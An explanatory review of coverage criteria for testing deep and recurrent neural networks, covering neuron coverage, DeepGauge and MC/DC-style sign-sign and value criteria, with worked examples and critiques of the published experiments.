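# Concolic testing and coverage criteria for deep and recurrent neural networks

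## What does it mean to cover a neural network with tests?

Coverage testing methods measure how much of a trained neural network's internal behaviour a set of test inputs has exercised. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers have long counted the parts of a program that their tests reach, and several safety standards, including aviation's, use these counts. Researchers began applying the idea to neural networks in 2017. They wanted to judge whether a set of tests was thorough and to set a target for programs that generate new tests automatically.

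One British group wrote three of the main papers. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted MC/DC, a coverage criterion that avionics developers apply to their most critical software. Youcheng Sun and Daniel Kroening were then at Oxford and Xiaowei Huang at Liverpool. Their co-authors James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. Sun, Kroening and Xiaowei Huang wrote *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) with Marta Kwiatkowska, Min Wu and Wenjie Ruan, all at Oxford. It describes a tool they built to generate tests that raise coverage. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) deals with recurrent networks, which read their input as a sequence. Wei Huang of Liverpool led that paper, with Sun, Sharp and Xiaowei Huang.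 The Ministry of Defence part-funded all three papers, and each states that it does not represent the ministry's views. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, also supported Kwiatkowska and Ruan.

### Coverage in ordinary software

A *test suite* is a finite set of inputs on which a tester runs a program. To learn anything from the run the tester also needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether each output is right. Neither of these settles when the tester may stop, and a *coverage criterion* is an attempt to fill that gap. It is a list of things in the program that the suite must exercise. The coverage figure is the share of the list that the suite does exercise. With R for the list of requirements and T for the suite, Sun and colleagues write it in the concolic paper as

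$$M(R,T)=\frac{|\{r\in R : T \text{ satisfies } r\}|}{|R|}$$

They treat this number as a proxy for confidence in the safety of the network under test. How good a proxy it is depends on what goes into R.

*Statement coverage* measures how many of a program's statements the tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular hexadecimal number. Random tests have almost no chance of hitting that number, so the program would pass. A coverage report would at least show that no test had run the code for that case, and somebody could then inspect it. The report doesn't show whether the code that did run was correct. The oracle has to check that, and a suite with a weak oracle can cover every statement and still miss every error.

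*Decision coverage* adds the requirement that each yes-or-no choice in the program come out both ways. Many decisions combine several conditions, though, and a test suite can flip the decision without revealing which condition was responsible. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, deals with this. For every condition in a decision it requires tests showing that the condition can by itself change the outcome. Sun and colleagues illustrate it in the MC/DC paper with the decision

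$$((a>3)\ \text{or}\ (b=0))\ \text{and}\ (c\neq 4)$$

and four tests:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Between them, Tests 1 and 2 make each condition, and the decision itself, true once and false once. But all three conditions change from one test to the other, so we can't tell which one changed the decision. If a programmer left out the first bracketed part and wrote only c ≠ 4, Tests 1 and 2 would still give the right answer. Test 3 would reveal the mistake, because the short version returns true where the full decision is false.

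With all four tests in hand, each condition has a pair that isolates it. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in c ≠ 4, and the outcome flips every time. So four of the eight possible combinations are enough. (Huang, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Xiaowei Huang with the same title as the paper, lists six tests for the same decision; two of them are superfluous.)

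### A network as a program

Most of the networks in this literature are *feedforward* classifiers. Numbers, say the pixels of an image, go in at one end, pass through layers of simple units called neurons, and come out as one score per label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The layers between input and output are the *hidden* layers, and each neuron in them does two things. Neuron l in layer k first takes the values v of the neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight w, and adds them up together with a constant b, the bias:

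$$u_{k,l}=b_{k,l}+\sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\,v_{k-1,h}$$

It then applies an activation function. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero:

$$v_{k,l}=\max(u_{k,l},\,0)$$

Training fixes the weights and biases.

Sun and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and all biases at zero. The first hidden layer computes 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. For the input (0, 1), these values are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer then computes 3, −2 and 8, and ReLU again sets the negative value to 0. An input's *activation pattern* records which neurons are on (1) and which are off (0), so the pattern for (0, 1) is 101 101. The pattern for (0, −1) is 010 011.

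Activation patterns matter because ReLU is the only nonlinear part of the network. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron is either a weighted sum or zero, and the network reduces to a linear function of its input. For example, the first neuron of the second hidden layer has the value 7x₁ + 3x₂ for every input with the pattern 101 101. Sun and colleagues therefore compare an activation pattern to an execution path, the route a program takes through its branches on one run.

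A thorough test suite would include at least one test for each pattern, but each extra neuron doubles the number of conceivable patterns. Six neurons allow up to 64. The smallest of the ten networks that the MC/DC paper tests on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 152 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Some patterns may be unreachable, but that hardly helps when the number is so large, and Huang gives more than 2^10,000 as an example. Even one test per pattern would not prove a network correct, because the scores still vary between inputs within a pattern, and the label can change with them. Coverage criteria for networks therefore all use a shorter list of cases to test.

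### Neuron coverage

Existing code coverage tools are poorly suited to neural networks because line coverage does not measure the weights, which distinguish a good network from a bad one. Huang writes a neuron as a program fragment in which a loop computes the weighted sum and an "if" then copies the result when it is positive. Every neuron uses the same few lines, so almost any input runs all of them.

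Pei and colleagues measured line coverage for fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets (handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps). Ten randomly picked test inputs per network were enough to cover 100% of the lines in its Python code, and for most networks a single input was enough.

Their alternative is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold t:

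$$\text{NCov}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N : \exists x\in T,\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here N is the set of neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. (The paper's formula has "for all" instead of "there exists", which would count only the neurons that every test activates, but the surrounding text makes clear that "there exists" is meant.) With t = 0.75 and ten random inputs per network, neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 94,059 neurons, to 33.1% on one of the small digit networks.

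Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. Their comparison shows only that neuron coverage can still differ between test suites when code coverage has reached its maximum. It does not show that neuron coverage separates good suites from bad ones, and later studies have mostly been discouraging on that question.

Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so a figure quoted without it means very little. Where layers produced values in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, and a neuron counted as covered only if its output fell in the top quarter of its layer's range. With a threshold of zero, the toy network above needs only two tests to reach 100% neuron coverage. The input (0, 1) activates four of the six neurons and (0, −1) activates the other two, so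 full coverage takes only two of the 64 possible activation patterns. Huang identifies this as the problem with neuron coverage, that 100% is too easy to reach. Yet in the DeepXplore experiment, the entire MNIST test set of 10,000 images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the three digit networks.

Some evidence suggests that activations reflect something about the input. Pei and colleagues ran 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits through LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. On average, an image activated about 84 neurons, pairs showing the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and pairs showing different digits shared 45.9. A suite with more kinds of digit will therefore tend to cover more neurons, although a tester could also count the kinds of digit directly.

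DeepXplore is a test generator as well as a metric. It takes several networks trained for the same job and treats disagreement between them as the sign of an error, so that nobody has to label the new inputs. If one driving network steers left and another steers right on the same photograph, at least one of them is probably wrong. The search begins from a seed input x that all the networks assign to the same class c. The program picks one network j at random and changes x step by step in the direction that increases

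$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network j's prediction away from those of the other networks. The last term raises neuron coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

The method produced between 789 and 2,000 disagreements from 2,000 seeds per network. To measure the effect of coverage, Pei and colleagues ran 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without the coverage term, three times. In the first run, the term raised neuron coverage from 69.4% to 70.6%, reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, and increased the average distance between the generated images and their seeds (the sum of all pixel changes) from 237.9 to 283.3. The other two runs showed the same pattern. They interpret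 the greater distance as greater diversity, and argue that a raw count of disagreements is a poor measure because tiny variations on one failure can inflate it. Their objection to raw counts is fair, but distance from the seed is a weak measure of diversity, because images can all be far from their seeds and still fail for the same reason.

### DeepGauge's finer criteria

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) divides each neuron's output values into regions instead of treating the neuron as simply on or off. It runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, low_n and high_n. The range between the two is the neuron's *major function region*, and everything outside it is the *corner-case region*. Faults may occur in either region, so *DeepGauge* proposes separate criteria for each.

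Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 over the training data, and four tests produce outputs of 1, 3.2, 3.8 and 12.

*k-multisection neuron coverage* cuts the range from low_n to high_n into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\text{KMNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}(\text{sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches})}{k\times|N|}$$

With k = 5, each section is 2 wide. The output 1 falls in the lowest section, 3.2 and 3.8 both fall in the next one up, and 12 is outside the range, so it isn't counted. The neuron scores 2/5, or 40%. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on test prioritisation, points out that a single test can reach at most one section per neuron, so it scores 1/k almost regardless of its content. The measure can therefore compare test suites but is of little use for choosing individual tests.

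*Neuron boundary coverage* looks at the corner cases. Let Upper be the set of neurons that some test pushes above high_n, and Lower the set that some test pushes below low_n. Then

$$\text{NBCov}(T)=\frac{|\text{Upper}|+|\text{Lower}|}{2\times|N|}$$

The output 12 exceeds 10, no output falls below 0, and the example neuron scores 1/2. If it is a ReLU neuron it can never score more, since its output cannot go below zero. *Strong neuron activation coverage* leaves the lower side out:

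$$\text{SNACov}(T)=\frac{|\text{Upper}|}{|N|}$$

On this count the same neuron scores 1/1.

*Top-k neuron coverage* concerns a neuron's standing within its layer. It is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

$$\text{TKNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{i}\text{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

where top_k(x, i) is the set of the k neurons with the largest outputs in layer i on input x. If the example neuron has two neighbours in its layer, and they output 5 and 7 on the fourth test, then its own 12 is the largest and the suite covers it for k = 1. Had it come second on every test, the suite would cover it only for k = 2 or more.

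Ma and colleagues also count top-k neuron patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer, taken across all layers. On larger networks, nearly every image can produce its own pattern, so the count mostly reflects the number of images. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two ImageNet classifiers, 5,000 test images gave 4,999 different patterns even at k = 1.

Like neuron coverage before them, all the coverage percentages in this family are based on counts of individual neurons. Sun and colleagues object that these measures ignore the causal relation between one layer and the next, which their MC/DC-style criteria are meant to capture.

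### Adversarial examples as the stand-in for bugs

None of these figures shows whether the network got anything wrong. A tester needs an oracle to determine that, and the specification for an image classifier is roughly "whatever a person would see in the picture". Sun and colleagues point out that generated images can't be checked directly against this specification because there are too many possible inputs and human labelling is too expensive.

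An *adversarial example* is an input very close to a correctly classified one that the network labels differently. Two images that look the same to a person should get the same label, so a difference in labels is an error that a program can detect without human help. The MC/DC paper counts adversarial examples among the most prominent safety concerns about these networks, and it states that the "bugs" in its experiments are adversarial examples.

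There are several ways to measure how close two inputs are. Take a three-pixel image with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and an altered copy with the values (0.2, 0.6, 0.8). The *L-infinity distance* is the largest change to any one value, here 0.1. The *L0 distance* is the number of values that changed, here 2. The *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of squared changes, about 0.14. The tester picks one of these distances and a bound b. In the concolic paper, a generated input is valid if it lies within b of some input whose correct label is already known, and it fails the test if the network labels it differently from the nearest such input. Huang and colleagues do much the same in testRNN, using an adjustable Euclidean distance from the seed inputs.

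If b is too large, the rule admits images whose true label has changed, and if b is too small, it misses errors. Sun and colleagues say only that the right value depends on the problem. Because the rule compares the network with itself, the test also passes when the network mislabels the original and the copy in the same way. An input farther than b from every known one, perhaps a road in unfamiliar weather, gets no verdict.

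Ma and colleagues also used adversarial images as a stand-in for defects when they checked whether their criteria respond to defects. DeepGauge had no test generator of its own, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, so they generated images with four published attack methods, added them to the ordinary test set and measured coverage again. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, images from an attack called JSMA raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They infer from results like these that higher coverage may go with a higher chance of detecting defects.

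The experiment is weak evidence for that. The enlarged suites held 20,000 images against the original 10,000, and there was no comparison with suites enlarged by 10,000 ordinary images, so some of the rise in coverage may come from size alone. The experiment also tested whether adding inputs chosen to cause errors raises coverage, whereas a tester wants to know whether raising coverage will expose errors. Even adding such inputs did not always raise coverage. Adding 10,000 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will alter the label, left strong activation coverage unchanged at 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5.

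## How was MC/DC carried over to neural networks?

MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A trained network contains no explicit decisions, so applying MC/DC to one means first choosing what counts as a decision and what counts as a condition. Sun and colleagues treat every neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The weighted sum that gives the neuron its value replaces the Boolean expression.

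This choice rests on the common claim that, in trained networks, neurons in deeper layers represent more complex attributes of the input. For example, a neuron that responds to wheels might draw on earlier neurons that respond to curves. If so, a thorough test suite should exercise the effect of the curve neurons on the wheel neuron, as well as the presence of each feature.

### Neuron pairs and two kinds of change

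Each requirement concerns a *neuron pair*, which consists of a condition neuron in layer k and a decision neuron in layer k+1. If layer k has s_k neurons and the network has K layers, the number of pairs is

$$|O|=\sum_{k=2}^{K}s_k\,s_{k-1}$$

The toy network of the previous section has layers of 2, 3, 3 and 2 neurons, which gives 6 + 9 + 6 = 21 pairs, nine of them between the hidden layers. The smallest of the paper's MNIST networks has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, with 2,860 pairs between them. That is many more than the 152 items of neuron coverage, but still few enough for a program to work through.

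Later versions of the paper replace the single neuron with a *feature*, which is any set of neurons in one layer. This helps with convolutional networks, where groups of neurons apply the same weights to different parts of an image. A single neuron is a feature of size one. The definitions below use single neurons, as the MNIST experiments do.

A Boolean condition can only switch between true and false, but a neuron can change in more than one way. Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. The first, a *sign change*, occurs when the neuron is on for one input and off for the other. They count a neuron as on whenever ReLU leaves its weighted sum unchanged, so a sum of exactly zero counts as on, and their main example depends on this.

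A *value change* occurs when the neuron's value differs significantly between the two inputs. The tester defines what counts as significant with a function g that returns true or false. For example, g might require an absolute difference of at least d, or a ratio above d or below 1/d.

A feature made up of several neurons has a sign change if all of its neurons change sign, and no sign change if none of them do. If only some change sign, neither condition holds.

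### The four criteria

Write sc for a sign change, vc for a value change and nsc for the statement that no neuron in a set changes sign. P_k is the set of all neurons in layer k. Two inputs cover the pair of condition neuron n_{k,i} and decision neuron n_{k+1,j} under the following criteria if they meet these requirements:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SS:}\quad & sc(n_{k,i})\ \wedge\ nsc(P_k\setminus\{n_{k,i}\})\ \wedge\ sc(n_{k+1,j})\\
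\text{VS:}\quad & vc(g,n_{k,i})\ \wedge\ nsc(P_k)\ \wedge\ sc(n_{k+1,j})\\
\text{SV:}\quad & sc(n_{k,i})\ \wedge\ nsc(P_k\setminus\{n_{k,i}\})\ \wedge\ vc(g,n_{k+1,j})\ \wedge\ nsc(\{n_{k+1,j}\})\\
\text{VV:}\quad & vc(g_1,n_{k,i})\ \wedge\ nsc(P_k)\ \wedge\ vc(g_2,n_{k+1,j})\ \wedge\ nsc(\{n_{k+1,j}\})
\end{aligned}$$

*Sign-sign coverage*, or SS coverage, is the closest to MC/DC. It requires that the condition neuron switch on or off, that every other neuron in its layer stay as it was, and that the decision neuron switch too.

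The other three criteria exist because a network can go wrong without any switching of this kind. Under *value-sign coverage* (VS), no neuron in the condition layer switches, but the condition neuron's value changes significantly and the decision neuron switches. Under *sign-value coverage* (SV), the condition neuron switches and the decision neuron's value changes significantly without switching the neuron on or off. Under *value-value coverage* (VV), both neurons change in value but neither switches. Sun and colleagues point out that a network's label depends on the values in the layer before the output, so a change in those values can alter the label even if no neuron switches.

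The coverage figure is the share of neuron pairs that some two tests in the suite cover. For a criterion f, a network N and a test suite T,

$$M_f(N,T)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in O : \exists\, x_1,x_2\in T,\ f(\alpha,x_1,x_2)\}|}{|O|}$$

The first version of the paper used *distance-sign coverage* instead of VS coverage. It required the decision neuron to change sign while the values of the whole layer moved by no more than a set distance. It did not single out a condition neuron, so two inputs that covered one pair also covered every other pair with the same decision neuron. VS coverage at least requires the value of a specific neuron to change.

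### Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage

Sun and colleagues call a coverage criterion M₁ *weaker than* another criterion M₂ if every test suite that achieves 100% coverage under M₂ also achieves 100% coverage under M₁.

Neuron coverage (with a threshold of zero) is weaker than SS coverage, in the sense that any test suite with 100% SS coverage also has 100% neuron coverage. Suppose that no test in the suite turns on some hidden neuron. Covering a pair in which that neuron is the decision requires two tests that give it different signs, so one of them must turn it on. No test does, so all those pairs stay uncovered and SS coverage is below 100%.

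The reverse does not hold. In the toy network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough for 100% neuron coverage. But all three neurons in the first hidden layer and two of the three in the second change sign between these inputs, so the two tests cover no pair under SS.

The DeepGauge criteria fit into the same ordering if the tester chooses a suitable value function g. For example, boundary coverage (counting only upper bounds) is weaker than SV coverage when g requires the decision neuron to exceed its highest value on the training data. The four MC/DC-style criteria are incomparable, so full coverage under one does not guarantee full coverage under another.

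The strongest criterion is *safety coverage*, which requires a test for each activation pattern. Sun and colleagues consider it intractable. They rank SS coverage below it because SS coverage depends only on the signs. This ranking holds only if the list of pairs excludes any that no two inputs can cover. Otherwise, SS coverage may stay below 100% even for a suite that reaches every possible pattern.

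The ordering applies to complete coverage, which testers rarely achieve. It does not imply that a suite with 80% SS coverage is better than one with 80% neuron coverage, or that either will find more errors.

### A worked example

The toy network's first hidden layer consists of n₂₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, n₂₂ = −2x₂ and n₂₃ = −x₁ + x₂. With v for their values after ReLU, the second hidden layer computes

$$\begin{aligned}
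n_{31}&=2v_{21}-7v_{22}+v_{23}\\
n_{32}&=3v_{21}+6v_{22}-5v_{23}\\
n_{33}&=-v_{21}+4v_{22}+9v_{23}
\end{aligned}$$

Sun and colleagues use six inputs to illustrate their criteria. The table gives each neuron's sum before ReLU, so a negative number means the neuron is off.

| Input | n₂₁ | n₂₂ | n₂₃ | n₃₁ | n₃₂ | n₃₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
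| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair (n₂₁, n₃₁) under SS. Neurons n₂₁ and n₃₁ go from on to off, while n₂₂ stays on (its value of zero counts as on) and n₂₃ stays off.

For VS coverage, the example uses the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). No neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign between them, but n₃₃ falls from 8 to −0.5 and switches off. For SV coverage, it uses (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1). Here n₂₁ switches on by itself and n₃₂ drops from 12 to 2.1, a ratio of about 5.7. The paper's table also mistakenly marks n₃₃ as changing sign between these two inputs, although 8 and 0.5 are both positive, but the example doesn't depend on this. For VV coverage, it uses (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5). No neuron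 in the first hidden layer changes sign, and n₃₃ falls from 8 to 2.7.

### Does the condition neuron act by itself?

SS coverage is meant to provide evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron. In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues explain that the other neurons in the layer must keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent". This reasoning is sound for a Boolean decision, because a condition such as b = 0 has only a truth value, so fixing the truth values of the other conditions fixes everything else that could affect the outcome. But a neuron that stays on can still change from 0.01 to 100, and the next layer receives that value, so the other neurons can affect the decision neuron without changing sign.

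Between two inputs, the decision neuron's sum changes by

$$\Delta u_{k+1,j}=w_{k,i,j}\,\Delta v_{k,i}+\sum_{h\neq i}w_{k,h,j}\,\Delta v_{k,h}$$

The first term is the effect of the condition neuron, and the sum is the effect of the others. SS coverage forces a neuron's contribution to the sum to be zero only if the neuron is off for both inputs. Neurons that are on for both inputs can contribute any amount.

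The following check of the SS example is not in Sun and colleagues' papers. On the input (0.1, 0), the first hidden layer outputs 0.4, 0 and 0, and n₃₁ is 0.8. Switching off only n₂₁ lowers n₃₁ to 0, which still counts as on. Raising only n₂₂ from 0 to 2, its value on the other input, lowers n₃₁ to 0.8 − 14 = −13.2, which switches it off. On the other input, turning n₂₁ on raises n₃₁ only from −14 to −13.2, so n₃₁ stays off. The change in n₂₂ therefore caused the flip, although the SS criterion attributes it to n₂₁.

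The problem also occurs when no neuron's value is exactly zero. The example above depends on counting zero as on, since otherwise n₂₂ would change sign and the two inputs would not cover the pair. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.2) cover the pair (n₂₂, n₃₁) without any zeros. From the first input to the second, n₂₂ goes from −1 to 0.4, n₂₁ stays on but falls from 4.5 to 0.6, n₂₃ stays off, and n₃₁ goes from 9 to −1.6. Starting from the first input, turning on n₂₂ alone leaves n₃₁ on at 6.2, and n₃₁ turns off only when n₂₁ falls as well. Starting from the second input, turning off n₂₂ alone does turn n₃₁ on, so the condition has an independent effect in only one direction.

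The SV example is worse, because the condition neuron n₂₁ pushes the decision neuron n₃₂ in the opposite direction to the change that the criterion attributes to it. When n₂₁ switches on, it adds 0.9 to n₃₂. But n₃₂ still drops from 12 to 2.1, because n₂₂ falls from 2 to 0.2, which subtracts 10.8.

VS and VV coverage are even worse at isolating a cause because they allow every neuron in the condition layer to change value at once. In the paper's VV example, one pair of inputs covers n₃₃ together with each of the three neurons before it.

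Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the toy inputs to keep the numbers easy, and that their generators find much better pairs. This is plausible because the generators look for small input changes, which should disturb the other neurons less. But the criterion doesn't require this, and the coverage figure doesn't show how many pairs would fail the check. A tool could check each pair it found by recomputing one weighted sum.

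### Other objections to the analogy

Sekhon and Fleming (2019) address the same weakness in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*. They argue that a neuron's value depends on combinations of values in the previous layer, and that the MC/DC-style criteria don't consider a neuron's context in its own layer. SS coverage does constrain that context by requiring the neighbours to keep their signs. But once two inputs have covered a pair, no further test has to show whether the condition has the same effect when its neighbours are in a different state.

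Sekhon and Fleming's alternative uses groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. For any two of the three, the test suite must include every combination of on and off. On three small digit networks, ten random images covered 8.9% of the groups on average, and 550 generated images covered 31%. Of the generated images, 483 (87.8%) exposed what they call corner-case behaviour, which they contrast with a maximum of 11% for DeepCover, the tool that came with the MC/DC paper. The two figures aren't comparable, because Sekhon and Fleming changed the brightness of whole images and counted disagreements between several networks as errors, whereas Sun and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter one network's answer. The groups of three don't establish independent effects either, because nothing has to stay fixed between tests.

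Sekhon and Fleming also object that the experiments used relatively small networks and that the method assumes feedforward, fully connected ones. The journal version of the MC/DC paper, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), doesn't cite them but partly addresses these objections. It includes convolutional networks and one very large network, and it notes that unconnected features have no causal effect on each other. It doesn't cover recurrent networks or answer the objection about combinations of neurons.

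Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, question whether tests should aim to cover a network's internal structure. Each condition in a program describes a scenario that the programmer had in mind, so covering the conditions also covers a range of situations. Developers cannot assign a meaning to an individual neuron in this way and can only study it after training to try to work out what it responds to. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect less direct benefit from covering neurons than from covering the kinds of situation in the data, although they describe the two approaches as complementary.

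This objection is harder to answer than the one about independence. A better definition could ensure that n₂₁ switches n₃₁, but a tester would still not know why that matters for the task. The case for the criteria then depends on whether tests that satisfy them find errors.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, with randomly chosen architectures of three to five hidden layers. Each reached at least 97.0% accuracy on the validation data. They then used linear programming to search for tests that cover each neuron pair, starting from known images and minimizing the largest change to any pixel. For each criterion, they recorded the coverage and the *adversarial share*, the percentage of test pairs that are adversarial examples.

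| Criterion | Coverage, ten networks | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| VS | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| SV | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| VV | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

SS coverage was the hardest to achieve. Three networks stayed below 90%, and all three have five hidden layers, though a fourth network of that depth reached 98.4%. A layer-by-layer breakdown for three of the networks shows that deeper pairs tend to be harder to cover, and Sun and colleagues suggest starting from a larger set of images in such cases. They found most of the adversarial examples when testing the middle layers.

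The high coverage shows that the generator can meet the criteria's requirements, which are so intricate that random search would be very inefficient. Sun and colleagues take the shares of adversarial examples as evidence that the criteria are useful. But they didn't run a generator that looked for equally small changes without regard to neuron pairs, so we don't know whether the criteria helped find the errors.

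The VV figures are also weak evidence of one neuron's influence on another. A decision neuron's value counted as changed only if it grew at least fivefold (twofold for SV coverage), and Sun and colleagues admit that they picked these thresholds by experiment. But to save time they left g₁, the function that defines a significant change in the condition neuron, unspecified. Without it, the condition neuron plays no particular role, and any two inputs that cover one pair also cover every other pair with the same decision neuron, as in the distance-sign criterion of the first version. The VV results therefore measure how many decision neurons the tests reached.

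They also use the two figures together to assess the network itself, which they consider robust if its coverage is high and its adversarial share is low. The distance of the adversarial examples from the original images gives more detail, since a robust network should err only after larger changes. The preprint explains this correctly, but the journal version reverses it, describing a network as more robust when most of its adversarial examples lie at a small distance.

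#### A shorter list of pairs

In a fully connected network, the number of pairs grows with the product of neighbouring layer sizes. To reduce this number, Sun and colleagues kept only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights in absolute value for each decision neuron, reasoning that these probably have the most influence. For the smallest network, this cuts the pairs between hidden layers from 2,860 to 850. Across the ten networks, SS coverage and the adversarial share rose or fell by at most about four percentage points.

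They conclude that the shortcut can serve as a fast first pass and even as an alternative to full SS coverage. It does reduce the computation that testing requires, but it is less clear whether the short list finds the same errors as the long one, because two test suites can have the same proportion of adversarial examples and still expose different weaknesses.

### Gradient search for larger networks

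Linear programming becomes too slow for networks with millions of neurons, and it doesn't work with smooth activation functions such as tanh. For these cases Sun and colleagues wrote a search program that uses the network's gradient, meaning the direction in which small changes to the input alter the output fastest. To cover a given pair, the program

1. takes an image x₁ from the dataset and makes an altered copy x₂;
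2. checks whether x₁ and x₂ already satisfy the criterion, and if so returns them;
3. otherwise adjusts the step size and checks the requirements on the other neurons alone, ignoring the pair itself;
4. moves x₂ back towards x₁ if too many other neurons have changed, or farther away if they have not;
5. repeats from step 2 for a limited number of steps, then goes on to the next image.

If no image works, the program skips the pair. The pair may still be coverable, because the program only searches along the gradient from the images it has.

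The altered copy in step 1 is made with the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), a standard attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The search for coverage therefore starts from an image designed to cause a mistake.

The program achieved more than 90% SS coverage on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the journal version adds that 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial examples. On MNIST, where linear programming produced the tests, between 5.8% and 18.9% were adversarial. The dataset and type of network also differ, but the FGSM attack at the start of the CIFAR-10 search may well explain much of the gap. Running FGSM alone, with the same limits on the change, would have shown how much the coverage requirement added.

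Sun and colleagues also observe that tests aimed at decision neurons in deeper layers of this network found adversarial examples closer to the original images. They suggest that developers could use this information to debug or tune a network.

The largest test subject was VGG16, a network for classifying ImageNet photographs. It has too many neuron pairs to cover them all, so the tests used a random sample of 2,000 feature pairs. According to the journal version, the decisions were single neurons and the conditions were arbitrary sets of up to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1.0% of the neurons in the layer. The share of adversarial examples was 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% respectively. Smaller sets led to adversarial examples closer to the original image. In one example, the network labelled a traffic light as lipstick. About half of the pixels changed, each by a very small amount.

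These results show that the search can run on a network of realistic size. They give little support to the idea that a feature is something the network has learned, because the sets were arbitrary. Sun and colleagues mention methods for extracting meaningful features from images but didn't use them here.

Another run on VGG16 combined SV coverage with DeepGauge's boundary criterion, which required the decision neuron to exceed its highest value on the training data. The condition sets could include up to 10% of a layer's neurons. The share of adversarial examples rose to 22.7%, but the average L-infinity distance from the original image was 3.49, many times greater than for SS coverage. Pushing neurons beyond their usual range evidently takes large changes to the image, which make it less certain that the original label still applies.

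### What the journal version added

The journal version has the same four definitions and the same MNIST results as the later preprint. It also reports two new experiments.

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues examined whether testing can help a developer choose between networks. They trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, a complex one with 14,208 hidden neurons and a simple one with 1,536. SS coverage was 99.7% for the complex network and 100% for the simple one. The share of adversarial examples was about 1.5% for the complex network and about 7% for the simple one, which was also more vulnerable to FGSM attacks. The better network could therefore be identified from the adversarial share, but not from SS coverage, which was nearly the same for both and slightly higher for the worse one.

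The journal version acknowledges that tests focused on adversarial examples are not effective for assessing whether a network does its job. In the other experiment, Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether SS coverage also reflects the variety of a test suite. They measured it first on the MNIST validation images of 0, then on those of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with the zeros alone, as did a version of DeepGauge's multisection coverage with two sections per neuron. SS coverage started low and rose steadily with each added digit, to roughly 30% at most. Sun and colleagues conclude that SS coverage is a good proxy for functional coverage, the share of the network's intended tasks that the tests exercise.

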